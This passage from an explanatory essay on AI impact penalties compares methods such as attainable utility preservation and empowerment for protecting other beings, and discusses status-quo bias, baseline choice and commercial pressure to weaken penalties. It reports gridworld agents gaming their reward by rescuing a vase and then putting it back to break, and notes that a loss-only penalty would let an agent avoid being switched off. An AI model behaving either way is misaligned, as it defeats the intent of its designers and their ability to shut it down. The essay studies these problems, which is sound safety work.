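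| Franzmeyer and colleagues | That it exists and how it moves | None, unless the agent is told to help them | May keep it away from narrow places it needs | None |
| Joint empowerment, tested by Yang and colleagues | That it exists and what it can do | Gains in about half of the layouts tested | Requires a list of its possible actions | None |
| Heitzig and Potham | That it exists and how it would act for each possible goal | Strong protection, especially with few options | None, or possibly more than humans get | None |

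An unrecognised being, such as a program that can suffer, does best under methods that don't need to identify it. But attainable utility preservation would give little protection to a program that the agent could delete and later run again, or to one that suffered while it worked, because neither the deletion nor the suffering would reduce what the agent could do. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) warns against relying too much on human agency as a model when looking for agency in animals and AI systems. A method that starts by identifying agents will leave out any it fails to recognise.

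### When preserving options blocks change

Many useful changes take an option away from someone. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, several agents want to play with a doll, and the agent that has it must decide where to leave it. If it considers everyone's average benefit, it moves the doll closer to most of them. If it counts losses and ignores gains, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one agent worse off.

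The same rule could keep in place a weir that stops trout from reaching their spawning beds. Suppose removing it would leave a mill owner worse off by 1 and each of a hundred anglers better off by 10. The rule counts the mill owner's loss but none of the anglers' gains, so anyone who benefits from the status quo has almost a veto.

Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent penalised only for losses could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on leaves it able to do more. So building a trout passage around a weir could carry the same penalty as draining a pond. The method also favours the status quo because it compares every action with doing nothing. An agent that leaves a hen in a cage receives no penalty.

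A better comparison is hard to find. If the agent compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own good work. In the gridworld tests, some agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break. The usual version avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But if the agent has opened a sluice gate to let a boat out of the pond, doing nothing lets the pond drain, so closing the gate counts as a change and carries a penalty.

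The interviewer on AXRP discussed a similar case, in which a robot opens a door and wind blows through it. He suggested that the robot could prevent wind damage without interfering with what people choose to do. Turner expected this distinction to become messy, and animals are one reason it could. An agent that classed beavers with the wind might clear away their dams as damage, but it would leave the dams alone if it classed beavers with people.

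Firms might weaken even a good penalty. Turner said on the AXRP podcast that he had become less hopeful about such methods for very capable AI, partly because competition would push firms to allow their agents a little more impact. In the pond example, a firm whose system takes the detour earns 7, while a rival that lowers the penalty weight earns 10.
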